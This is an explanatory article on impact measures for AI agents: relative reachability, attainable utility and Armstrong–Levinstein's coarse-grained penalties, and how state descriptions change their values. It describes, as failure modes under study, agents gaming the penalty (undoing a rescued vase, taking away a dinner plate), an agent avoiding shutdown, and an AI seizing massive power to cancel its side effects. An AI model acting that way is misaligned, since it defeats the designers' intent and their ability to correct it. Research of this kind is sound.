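# How impact measures for AI agents depend on state representation and world-model ontology

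## What an impact measure computes and where the description of states enters

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an action or plan changes the world. AI safety researchers study these rules because a designer can subtract the number from an agent's reward to discourage large changes. (An agent is any system that chooses actions to score well on a reward function, a formula that rates situations or actions.) The rule computes the number only from a description of the world, so a person or training process must first decide which facts belong to a state and how finely to tell states apart. Two descriptions of the same room can therefore give different numbers for the same action.

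Impact measures address the difficulty of listing every side effect an agent should avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since going round it takes time and breaking it carries no penalty. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short-circuit a socket, and a list of penalties covers only the damage somebody thought to include. A reward function that covers one small part of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, and an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

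This is why researchers want a general penalty on change. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing) and that they tend to be bad, because the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that human values are complicated and that a general heuristic such as low impact may be easier to capture. Much of this work therefore aims for a value-neutral measure, which a program can compute without information about what humans care about.

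Penalising "change" is difficult even in this room, because the robot pushes the air about as it crosses the floor, and before long practically every molecule is somewhere other than it would have been. Measured by the number of displaced particles, the careful trip round the vase has about as much impact as the careless one. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call it the fundamental challenge that, physically, everything an agent does or leaves undone has an impact. People care about the vase but not the air, so an impact measure needs some basis for treating them differently.

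### The penalty and its parts

Most proposals share one shape. In notation close to that of Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, the agent receives at each time step $t$ the reward

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance of $s_t$ from the baseline $b_t$, which is often the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much deviation counts against task reward.

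Suppose the short path gives the robot a reward of 1 and the slower detour gives 0.9. Let $d$ be 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the short path scores 0.5 and the detour 0.9, so the robot takes the detour. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the short path scores 0.95, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. A weighted penalty can still allow damage that the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the example of making an omelette, which means breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would rule this out, but a penalty allows it if the task reward is large enough. This flexibility is dangerous if the task reward has no upper bound, so Armstrong and Levinstein impose one.

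The baseline needs nearly as much care as the deviation measure. Using the starting state as the baseline works only where the agent is the sole source of change. If a person is about to eat dinner, the food will soon be gone for good, and the robot can lower its penalty by taking the plate away. An inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and smashes. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline again. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, which they call the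 stepwise inaction baseline.

However, nobody observes what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent has to predict it, so an inaction baseline lacks whatever the agent's predictions leave out.

### State representation, world model and ontology

In practice, the $s_t$ in the formula is a description of the room rather than the room itself. A feature is one variable in such a description, for instance whether the vase is intact. A state representation is the whole description the measure uses. It can be a list of features, a camera image, or an embedding, which is a vector of numbers that a trained network computes from what the agent observes. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines a learned representation as a function from sequences of observations to a space of representations. Different functions can map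 the same camera footage to very different representations.

A world model is the agent's internal model for predicting what follows from its actions. In a typical definition, from *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the model uses a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions to predict how the task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve. The term is used loosely. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by the fidelity of its generated images, while a reinforcement-learning practitioner asks whether it improves performance on the task. The true state is generally hidden, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) stresses, so the agent works with a belief over possible states. If the vase is hidden behind the sofa, the penalty depends on the agent's guess about the vase.

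An ontology is the set of kinds of things and variables that a world model treats as existing. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "model" and "ontology" more or less interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because two models can agree on what exists and disagree on what will happen. Models also differ in ontology. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they may represent different components of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making.

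Suppose the ontology of the robot with the box includes solid objects, each with a position and a condition (whole or broken), but not air. Its world model is a trained network that predicts how those objects move and break, including that the vase will fall if the box hits it. The state representation used for the penalty contains only two of those variables, the box's position and the vase's condition.

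Each of these can change with little or no change to the others. If engineers retrain the network on better data, it may now predict that the vase will wobble and stay upright. This changes the forecast but not the ontology or the list. If the engineers remove the vase from the penalty's list, the network still predicts the breakage, but the penalty for it is zero. Changing the ontology is more disruptive. If the engineers install a model that tracks particles instead of objects, it has no variable called "vase", so the entry on the penalty's list refers to nothing until someone works out which arrangements of particles count as a whole vase. The new model also tracks all of the air, which a careless designer could now add to the list.

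### Three families of measure

The plainest deviation measures compute a distance. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the idea with feature functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$, each of which turns a state into a number, and collect the results in a vector $\Phi(s)$. One possible distance is then

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(b_t) \rVert_\infty\right]$$

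which is the expected size of the largest difference in any single feature. The choice of description enters through $\Phi$: which features are on the list, and in what units. Armstrong and Levinstein compare probability distributions over whole worlds instead of single states. Writing $X$ for the event that the AI starts up, $\neg X$ for the event that it does not, and $V_w$ for the values that a chosen set of variables takes in world $w$, they propose as one option the penalty

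$$\max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

If the only variable is whether the vase is whole this evening, and its probability is 0.20 with the robot running and 0.99 without, the penalty is 0.79. The description of states enters through the variables used in $V_w$. Worlds that agree on all of them are treated as the same world, which is called coarse-graining. If no variable depends on the vase's condition, breaking it adds nothing to the penalty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes both this proposal and the state distance of Amodei and colleagues as likely to be sensitive to the choice of variables and metric.

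Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, penalises the loss of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$; a discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. The deviation is

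$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

If the room is described by two facts, whether the vase is whole and which side the box is on, there are four states. A robot that has done nothing can reach all four. A robot that has carried the box round the vase can also reach all four, because it can carry the box back, so its deviation is 0. A robot that has smashed the vase can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so its deviation is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The measure averages over states because a cruder measure that checks only whether the baseline state is still reachable gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act. Breaking a hundred vases would then be penalized no more than breaking one. The average is taken over $S$, the set of states, which depends on the description. If the description leaves out the vase, $S$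 has only two states, both still reachable after the smash, so the deviation is 0.

Attainable utility preservation, due to Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, reward functions that serve only to measure impact and do not define the task. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the attainable utility after action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the best total the agent could achieve for $R_i$ from there, with later rewards counting for less. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

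$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

and the agent loses $\lambda$ times this penalty divided by a scale, which can be the sum of the $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$. Suppose one auxiliary reward pays while the vase stands and another pays while the robot is at the window, and each has an attainable utility of 10 if the robot does nothing. Smashing the vase takes the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty is 10, the scale is 20, and the ratio is 0.5. Swap the vase reward for one that the robot can collect just as well among the shards, and the ratio is 0. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that dodges its own shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure of losses alone would let that pass.

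The description of states enters here through the auxiliary set. Turner and colleagues found that this set need not be carefully chosen. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly drawn auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour, though the simplest version of the method failed a test in which the agent should leave its off-switch alone. Each random reward was still a function on the grid's list of states, which had to be fixed before any rewards were drawn. Whether attainable utility can avoid depending on a description is disputed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a version of the method into a design for agents that accept shutdown, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends it from attainable utilities to arbitrary scoring functions.

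Relative reachability and attainable utility are closer relatives than they look. Krakovna and colleagues write both as

$$d(s_t; b_t) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\left(V_x(b_t) - V_x(s_t)\right)$$

where $x$ runs over some list of "sources of value", $V_x$ is the value of a state according to $x$, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ either keeps only the losses or takes the absolute difference. For relative reachability the list contains states, and for attainable utility it contains reward functions. Neither measure can register a change that makes no difference to anything on its list.

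### The demand for invariance

In 2018 Alexander Turner, who was then developing attainable utility preservation, listed properties that an impact measure should have. One was being "ontology-invariant", meaning that the calculated impact should stay roughly the same if an agent represents the same perceptions differently but takes the same actions with the same effects. Turner no longer endorses using the list to grade impact measures, but this requirement is still a useful statement of what it would mean for a measure not to depend on how states are described. The requirement is demanding, because the measure would have to give the robot with the box about the same score whether the robot's model contained vases or only particles.

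Before any formula above can be computed, someone must specify $\Phi$, $V_w$, $S$ or the auxiliary set. Some differences in these choices are harmless. If a description doubles every deviation, halving $\lambda$ restores the original penalty. Other differences change which plan scores best, as removing the vase from the list does. Amodei and colleagues warned that the choice of representation and metric could decide whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Which of these choices alter the result, and can a designer avoid any of them?

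## How redescribing the same states changes a measured distance

A redescription changes how a designer writes down the states of the world, while the world itself stays as it was. Five kinds matter for impact measures:

1. Renaming states gives each state a new label, one for one, as when a warehouse renumbers its bays.
2. Rescaling a feature changes its unit or its zero point, as in going from metres to centimetres or from Celsius to Fahrenheit.
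3. Mixing features replaces them with combinations that still determine the old ones. Turning the axes of a floor plan is an example.
4. Duplicating or adding features puts a variable on the list a second time, or puts a new variable on it.
5. Splitting or merging states draws a distinction that the old description lacked, or drops one that it had.

These kinds of redescription overlap. Rescaling, mixing and duplicating are mathematically special cases of renaming, because they give each state a new description while keeping different states distinct. So a measure that stays the same under every renaming also stays the same under these three. Adding a new feature usually splits states, and only merging loses information.

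### Distances between two states

Suppose a warehouse robot pushes a crate one metre east and one metre north, so the crate's coordinates change by $\Delta x = 1$ and $\Delta y = 1$. The summed absolute difference, $|\Delta x| + |\Delta y|$, is 2. The Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}$, is about 1.41. The largest single difference, which Naiff and Goel offer as one way to compare lists of features, is 1.

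Now someone redraws the floor plan with its axes turned by 45 degrees, so that they point north-east and north-west. The new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the same push is 1.41 metres along $u$ and nothing along $v$. All three distances now equal 1.41. The summed difference has dropped by almost a third and the largest difference has risen by about two-fifths, although the crate is standing in the same spot. Only the Euclidean distance has kept its value. A short proof in *Sparse Approximate Factor Estimation for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) gives the general rule for distances of this type: apart from the Euclidean one, they survive only a reordering of the axes or a flip of their signs.

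The Euclidean distance does not survive every mixture, though. If the description lists $x$ and $x + y$ instead of $x$ and $y$, the push changes the two entries by 1 and 2, and the distance comes to 2.24. So a designer has to decide which variables are the basic ones, and the warehouse does not settle that. (Philosophers have argued more broadly that similarity depends on the language in which people describe things.)

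Changing the unit from metres to centimetres raises the summed difference from 2 to 200 and the Euclidean distance from 1.41 to 141. Dividing by the size of the baseline removes this dependence on the unit, and Naiff and Goel write attainable utility in such a normalised form. But the division also makes the result depend on the zero point, which the plain distance does not. If the crate starts 2 metres from each of two walls, the summed change is 2/4 = 0.5 of the baseline, in metres or centimetres. If the designer instead measures eastward from a point two metres further west, the crate starts at (4, 2) and the ratio falls to 2/6, or about 0.33.

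Duplicating a feature gives it extra weight. If $x$ is listed twice, eastward movement counts double, so the summed difference for the push rises from 2 to 3 and the Euclidean distance rises to 1.73. People are unlikely to list the same variable twice on purpose, but a long list can easily contain near-duplicates, such as a crate's position and its distance from the west wall.

The largest single difference stays at 1 however often $x$ appears, because it depends only on the dimension that changes most. *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023), a paper on comparing the internal representations of neural networks, points out that smaller changes in other dimensions therefore don't affect it. If the robot pushes one crate 3 metres and a second crate 2 metres on the way, the distance is 3 with or without the second crate.

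Renaming states changes a measured distance when the measure treats their labels as numbers. Moving a crate from bay 1 to bay 3 is a distance of 2, but if the warehouse renumbers bay 3 as bay 9, the same move is a distance of 8. Merging states can increase or decrease a distance. If the description rounds positions to the nearest metre, a crate that slides from 0.4 to 0.6 metres is recorded as moving 1 metre, and one that slides from 0.6 to 1.4 metres is recorded as not moving.

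A designer could avoid nearly all of these effects by using a distance that is 0 if two states are the same and 1 if they differ. Renaming the states doesn't change this distance, so rescaling, mixing and duplicating don't either. But it gives a crate nudged by a millimetre the same score as a crate pushed through the wall.

### Distances between probability distributions

An agent rarely knows which state will follow from an action, so a measure may have to compare probabilities. Lindner and colleagues recommended this for chaotic environments, where any single predicted course of events will differ widely from the baseline no matter what the agent does. They proposed averaging over outside disturbances and measuring the divergence between the two resulting distributions. In 2021, they knew of no impact measure that did this.

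Suppose a crate can end up on its shelf, in the aisle one metre away, or at the loading dock ten metres away. The robot has two plans.

| | Shelf | Aisle | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aisle plan | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dock plan | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Write $p_i$ for the probability of state $i$ under a plan and $q_i$ for its probability under the baseline. Total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are

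$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|, \qquad KL = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For both plans, it is 0.3 and the KL divergence is 0.32 (with natural logarithms).

Neither formula contains any information about where the three places are. Khan and Zhang (2022), in *When Optimal Transport Meets Information Geometry*, explain that such divergences compare the heights of two distributions state by state and add up the results, so relabelling the states changes nothing. In the example, swapping the labels "aisle" and "dock" leaves the baseline unchanged and turns one plan into the other, so any measure unaffected by relabelling must give the two plans the same number, even though one sends the crate ten times as far.

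Relabelling states, even when it merges some of them, cannot increase the KL divergence or total variation between two distributions. When two states merge, the new state's probability is the sum of the old ones. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte, 2025), a paper on measuring ethnic segregation, gives the intuition that ignoring a distinction between groups should not make two populations look more different. Information theorists call this the data processing property. According to *Information Measures* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014), it holds for all f-divergences, the family that includes KL divergence and total variation. Renaming states without merging them therefore leaves these distances unchanged, because neither the renaming nor its reversal can increase them.

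If the description merges shelf and aisle into "storage", the aisle plan has the same distribution as the baseline and scores 0 on both measures. The dock plan's total variation stays at 0.3, and its KL divergence falls from 0.32 to 0.31.

Splitting a state reverses a merge, but it doesn't always raise the measured distance. Dividing the dock into a left and a right bay leaves both measures unchanged if the crate is equally likely to land in either bay, with or without the robot. If the dock plan instead always uses the left bay, its KL divergence rises from 0.32 to 0.60 and its total variation from 0.30 to 0.35. Splitting changes a measure only if the new distinction carries information about the agent. *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (2015) proves that a divergence with the data processing property keeps its value when the merged states all have the same ratio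 of $p$ to $q$. For KL divergence the converse also holds, so merging states with different ratios always lowers it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty that takes the largest gap over cells shrinks when an unrelated variable is added to the description. In the earlier vase example, the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.99, and the penalty was 0.79. Suppose we add a variable unrelated to the robot, such as the last digit of a share price, with all ten digits equally likely. Each cell now specifies both the vase and the digit, so every probability is a tenth of what it was and the penalty falls to 0.079. Total variation stays at 0.79. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that a powerful AI cannot change much without disturbing some of them, but with this formula each unrelated variable they add also reduces the penalty. They offer the formula only as one possibility,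 and total variation over the same cells would avoid this reduction.

### When the divergence becomes infinite

Armstrong and Levinstein considered KL divergence, which looks like the natural choice, but found that it fails when the description includes the agent. Every world in one distribution then contains an AI that has started up, and no world in the other does. The formula divides by a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite in either order of comparison, and a robot that starts up and stands still gets the same score as one that demolishes the warehouse.

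Armstrong and Levinstein suggested looking for a divergence with an upper bound, but left open whether one would work. A bound is not enough by itself. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), a paper on training image generators, compares two distributions that lie on parallel lines a distance $\theta$ apart. At any nonzero gap, KL divergence is infinite, total variation is 1, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, is $\log 2$. None of these values depends on the size of the gap. In the warehouse, total variation would be 1 for both the idle robot and the demolition.

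Armstrong and Levinstein's candidates were bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures built from convex functions. A simple example is the sum of squared differences in probability, $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$. This sum still varies when the two distributions have no world in common, because it is larger when the probability is concentrated on a few worlds. It may therefore detect an AI that steers the future into one narrow outcome.

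However, it also changes when states are split in ways unrelated to the agent. In the vase example, adding the share-price digit cuts it from 1.25 to 0.125. Jiao and colleagues prove that this problem is general: with three or more states, KL divergence and its multiples are the only Bregman divergences that stay the same when states with matching ratios are merged. KL has no upper bound, so no useful bounded Bregman divergence can have that property. Merging states can even increase some Bregman divergences, as *On Bregman Distances and Divergences of Probability Measures* (2009) shows for a wider class. Using a bounded divergence to avoid infinite values therefore makes the measured distance depend again on how finely the designer divides the world into states.

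Another way to avoid an infinite divergence is to leave the agent out of the description. Armstrong and Levinstein require variables whose values are possible whether or not the AI is running. This rules out the AI's own electricity consumption but allows the whole county's, because the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. If the vase's condition is the only variable, the KL divergence is a finite 3.19. But it becomes infinite again if the description includes even one overlooked trace that occurs only when the AI is on, such as a status light.

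### Supplying a distance between states

Wasserstein distance does not have this problem. It treats probability as a quantity of sand and gives the least average distance over which one would have to carry the sand to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \gamma}\left[d(x, y)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the sand, and $d(x, y)$ is the distance between states $x$ and $y$. Both warehouse plans move 0.3 of the probability off the shelf. The aisle plan moves it one metre and scores 0.3, while the dock plan moves it ten metres and scores 3. Wasserstein distance also stays finite when two distributions do not overlap. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) illustrates this with two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point. As the points come together, the Wasserstein distance shrinks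 to zero, while KL divergence is infinite until they coincide.

Total variation is defined on any set of states, but Wasserstein distance also requires a distance $d$ between states, as *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* explains. In *Statistical Optimal Transport*, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) show that if the designer avoids this choice by setting $d$ to 0 for identical states and 1 for different ones, Wasserstein distance equals total variation. They also show that when each distribution puts all its probability on a single state, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between those two states. The earlier result for the crate therefore still holds, so if $d$ is the summed absolute difference, the diagonal push scores 2 on one floor plan and 1.41 on the other.

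So Wasserstein distance solves the problem of the running agent only if the designer judges how far apart individual states are. If the designer sets the distance between a lit status light and an unlit one at 0.01, a robot that starts up and does nothing else scores 0.01, and no fact about the warehouse determines that figure. Armstrong and Levinstein, discussing statistics that depend on a distance between worlds, hoped that the results would be similar across many natural choices of distance. A designer could test this for a given set of actions, but the turned floor plan shows that the results can differ even between two very natural choices.

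The table shows whether each measure keeps its value under redescription. It assumes that the mixed features still determine the old ones and that any bin boundaries for continuous variables are converted with the units. Redrawing the bins also splits and merges states.

| Measure | Renaming states | Rescaling one feature | Mixing features | Duplicating a feature | Merging states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
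| Same or different | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can fall, never rises |
| Summed absolute difference | Can change | Can change | Can change | Doubles its weight | Can rise or fall |
| Euclidean distance | Can change | Can change | Same if the axes only turn | Can rise | Can rise or fall |
| Largest single difference | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same | Can rise or fall |
| Largest gap over cells | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can rise or fall |
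| Total variation | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can fall, never rises |
| KL divergence | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can fall, never rises |
| Squared differences in probability | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can rise or fall |
| Wasserstein distance | Depends on $d$ | Depends on $d$ | Depends on $d$ | Depends on $d$ | Depends on $d$ |

No row keeps its value in every column. (Splitting states can also alter relative reachability and attainable utility.)

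### What the penalty weight can and cannot repair

Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ can undo a change of units that rescales every feature by the same factor, and Lindner and colleagues consider such conversion one of the weight's purposes. Krakovna and colleagues tuned their weight by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the best average performance. If the best value were 30 for distances in metres, it would be 0.3 for the same distances in centimetres, which the same search would also cover.

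That search used a score, hidden from the agent, that measured how well the agent satisfied the designer's true preferences. Such a score is easy to write for a toy grid. Without one, the obvious method is to start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent does something. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Even a change of units is therefore unsafe if nobody notices it.

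If redescribing the states reverses which of two actions has the larger impact, adjusting the weight $\lambda$ cannot restore the original order. Suppose the robot can clear a doorway by pushing the crate either diagonally, one metre east and one metre north, or 1.5 metres due east. The diagonal push earns a task reward of 1 and the straight push 0.9. By summed absolute difference, the diagonal push has an impact of 2 and the straight push 1.5, so any $\lambda$ above 0.2 makes the robot push straight. On the turned floor plan, the diagonal push has an impact of 1.41 and the straight push 2.12. The diagonal push now has both the higher reward and the lower penalty, so no positive $\lambda$ makes the robot push straight.

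Rescaling a single feature can do the same. If positions are in metres, moving a crate half a metre counts for less than warming the room by three degrees (0.5 against 3). If positions are in centimetres, the same move counts for far more (50 against 3). Adjusting a single weight on the whole penalty cannot correct this, because it scales both features equally.

Neither of these changes affects KL divergence or total variation, but merging states can change both. If the description treats shelf and aisle as the same place, the aisle plan scores 0 and the dock plan has a total variation of 0.3. If it treats shelf and dock as the same place, perhaps because both are under the same roof camera, the dock plan scores 0 and the aisle plan has a total variation of 0.3. When the two plans earn equal task rewards, the robot follows the aisle plan under the first description and the dock plan under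 the second, whatever the penalty weight.

In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste the plant releases. Some reactions produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, while others produce poison. If the state description records only total mass, a kilogram of either carries the same penalty, so the system favours whichever reaction produces the least waste for its output, even if that waste is mostly toxic. With a high $\lambda$ the system leaves the plant idle, and with a lower one it may run the plant and release the poison.

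## Coarse-graining: grouping states so that trivial differences do not count

In the chemical plant, recording only the total mass of waste hid the difference between oxygen and poison. But a designer has to ignore some differences between states, such as how the air moved when the robot went round the vase. In the LessWrong post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) compares the name of the next US president with the name of a plant in his back garden. People would say that the first matters more. But the plant pushes on the particles around it and those particles push on others, so if it had belonged to another species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. The two facts are equally important to someone who wants to track every particle.

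At this level of detail, total variation is 1 for every action, as in the comparison that included the running agent, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to prefer a careful plan to a careless one. Arbital's *Low impact*, a 2016 encyclopedia article by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the same failure for a penalty that counts how many variables an action affects. Twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy, so every action affects everything and the penalty is always at its maximum.

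A reader of Armstrong's post suggested trying the detailed comparison in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid whose squares switch on and off according to fixed rules. The AI would control a five-by-five block of squares. The designer would run the grid once with the AI and once without it, then count the squares that differ. Armstrong replied that this might work in theory, but the count might be too chaotic to be much use.

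Armstrong's alternative was to coarse-grain the worlds before comparing them.

### Twenty billion questions

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a "master" AI writes the source code of a "disciple" AI, which then acts in the world. The code travels along a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master makes two forecasts of the future, one in which the code arrives and one in which it does not. It compares them using a huge set of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage flowing through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. It groups worlds with very similar measurements, then adds up the differences between each group's probabilities under the two forecasts. The idea is that similar worlds should be about equally likely whether or not anyone built the disciple.

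Armstrong and Levinstein later simplified the set-up to a single AI and an event $X$, in which a signal reaches the AI and switches it on. The signal has to cross something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can therefore predict what the world would be like given $\neg X$, the event that the signal never arrived, without assuming anything impossible. $X$ can still be almost certain, because a prediction conditional on $\neg X$ does not depend on how likely $\neg X$ is. One complication is that designers whose AI fails to start will probably try again.

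They would also seal the AI in a box, to hide whether it is running rather than to restrain it. If people outside could see that it was on, their reactions would make the two sets of worlds differ even if the AI did nothing.

The designers then choose the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of them, as varied as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the method "twenty billion questions". Worlds in which all these variables have the same values belong to the same cell. Continuous variables such as air pressure need bins, since otherwise hardly any two worlds would match. As in the earlier vase example, the penalty is the largest gap over cells, $R = \max_w | P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg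 X) |$. Armstrong and Levinstein write its weight as $\mu$ instead of $\lambda$.

In a simple example, the only two variables are whether the air pressure in Dhaka is high or low and whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down. Without the AI, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. With the AI on, the exchange has a 0.9 chance of closing up, while the air pressure is still equally likely to be high or low. The two combinations in which the exchange closes up now have a probability of 0.45 each, and the other two have 0.05 each. Each probability has changed by 0.20, so $R$ is 0.20.

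A cell can contain both worlds where the AI is running and worlds where it is not, provided the designers leave out variables too closely tied to whether it is running, such as its electricity consumption.

Nobody needs to measure the variables, because the AI estimates $R$ from its own predictions. According to Armstrong and Levinstein, the variables don't need perfect definitions either. The designers could define the Shanghai closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing, but the definition would still sort worlds into cells the same way whether the AI was on or off. Such a definition is a bigger problem in an ordinary goal, because an AI meant to raise the closing numbers can tamper with the wire instead. In a penalty, the variables only have to change when something large happens. Armstrong said in the 2012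 discussion that a flawed definition of "iron" would do, provided it picked out something in the atmosphere that a misbehaving AI would disturb.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein expected this to make the AI harder to outwit, since it would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. But with their formula, extra variables can have the opposite effect. Adding the share-price digit, for example, cut the penalty for the broken vase to a tenth.

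### A derivation: how the number of cells changes the penalty

Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up in any of $n$ cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to end up in any of $n$ different cells. Each of these $2n$ cells has probability $1/n$ in one case and 0 in the other. The two measures are therefore

$$R = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad TV = \frac{1}{2}\left(2n \cdot \frac{1}{n}\right) = 1$$

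The AI has made every previously possible future impossible. Total variation is at its maximum, but $R$ is one billionth when there are a billion cells.

This is because the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed the larger one, so $R$ cannot exceed the highest probability that either forecast gives to any single cell. $R$ can be large only if one of the forecasts concentrates its probability in a few cells. The table compares three changes to a future that was equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 cells.

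| Effect of the AI | $R$ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| One cell becomes twice as likely and another becomes impossible | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The future moves to 1,000 other cells, all equally likely | 0.001 | 1 |
| The future moves to one new cell | 1 | 1 |

$R$ is the same for both changes, even though the first is trivial and the second is total, so no value of $\mu$ can make the AI accept the first and avoid the second.

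In a less abstract case, one variable records whether humanity survives the century, and thirty others are as unpredictable as coin tosses, with or without the AI. If humanity is certain to survive without the AI and certain to die out with it, $R$ is $1/2^{30}$, or about one billionth. The penalty works best against an AI that forces the whole world, including Dhaka's air pressure, into one narrow outcome, and works badly against one that does something terrible and leaves the rest to chance.

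The 2012 version avoids this problem because it adds up the gaps, which gives twice the total variation. In the extinction example it equals 2, its maximum, no matter how many coin tosses the designers include. But as the variables approach full physical detail, it rises to its maximum for every action, which is the problem coarse-graining was meant to solve.

A designer could instead compare the variables one at a time and penalise the largest gap in any of them. The extinction example then scores 1 regardless of the coin tosses. This fits Armstrong's remark in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* that a report of no intruders on any camera except camera 5, which is broken, should reassure nobody. But this version misses changes in the relationships between variables. If the AI made two stock exchanges always rise and fall on the same days, without changing how often each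 one rose, the penalty would be zero.

### Would the AI use its power to hold the world still?

Yudkowsky raised the first objection to the 2012 post. He argued that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its side effects and keep the world as close as possible to the course it would have taken without the AI. Weighting some cells more than others would not help. He called a huge penalty over the whole world "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

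Suppose the task is worth 1 and an ordinary plan for it has a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.8. If the AI could also release nanomachines that returned every variable to its expected course, the penalty would fall to 0 and the total would rise to 1, so the penalty would cause the AI to prefer the drastic plan.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but thought this criticism failed. The AI can always do nothing, which earns no task utility and incurs no penalty. If task utility can't exceed 1, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1, because doing nothing would be better. So the designers need a penalty of at least 1 for massive nanotechnology and at least one useful plan whose task utility exceeds its penalty. Christiano thought this "isn't so hard" if the designers can find a coarse-graining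 on which the AI should have very little effect.

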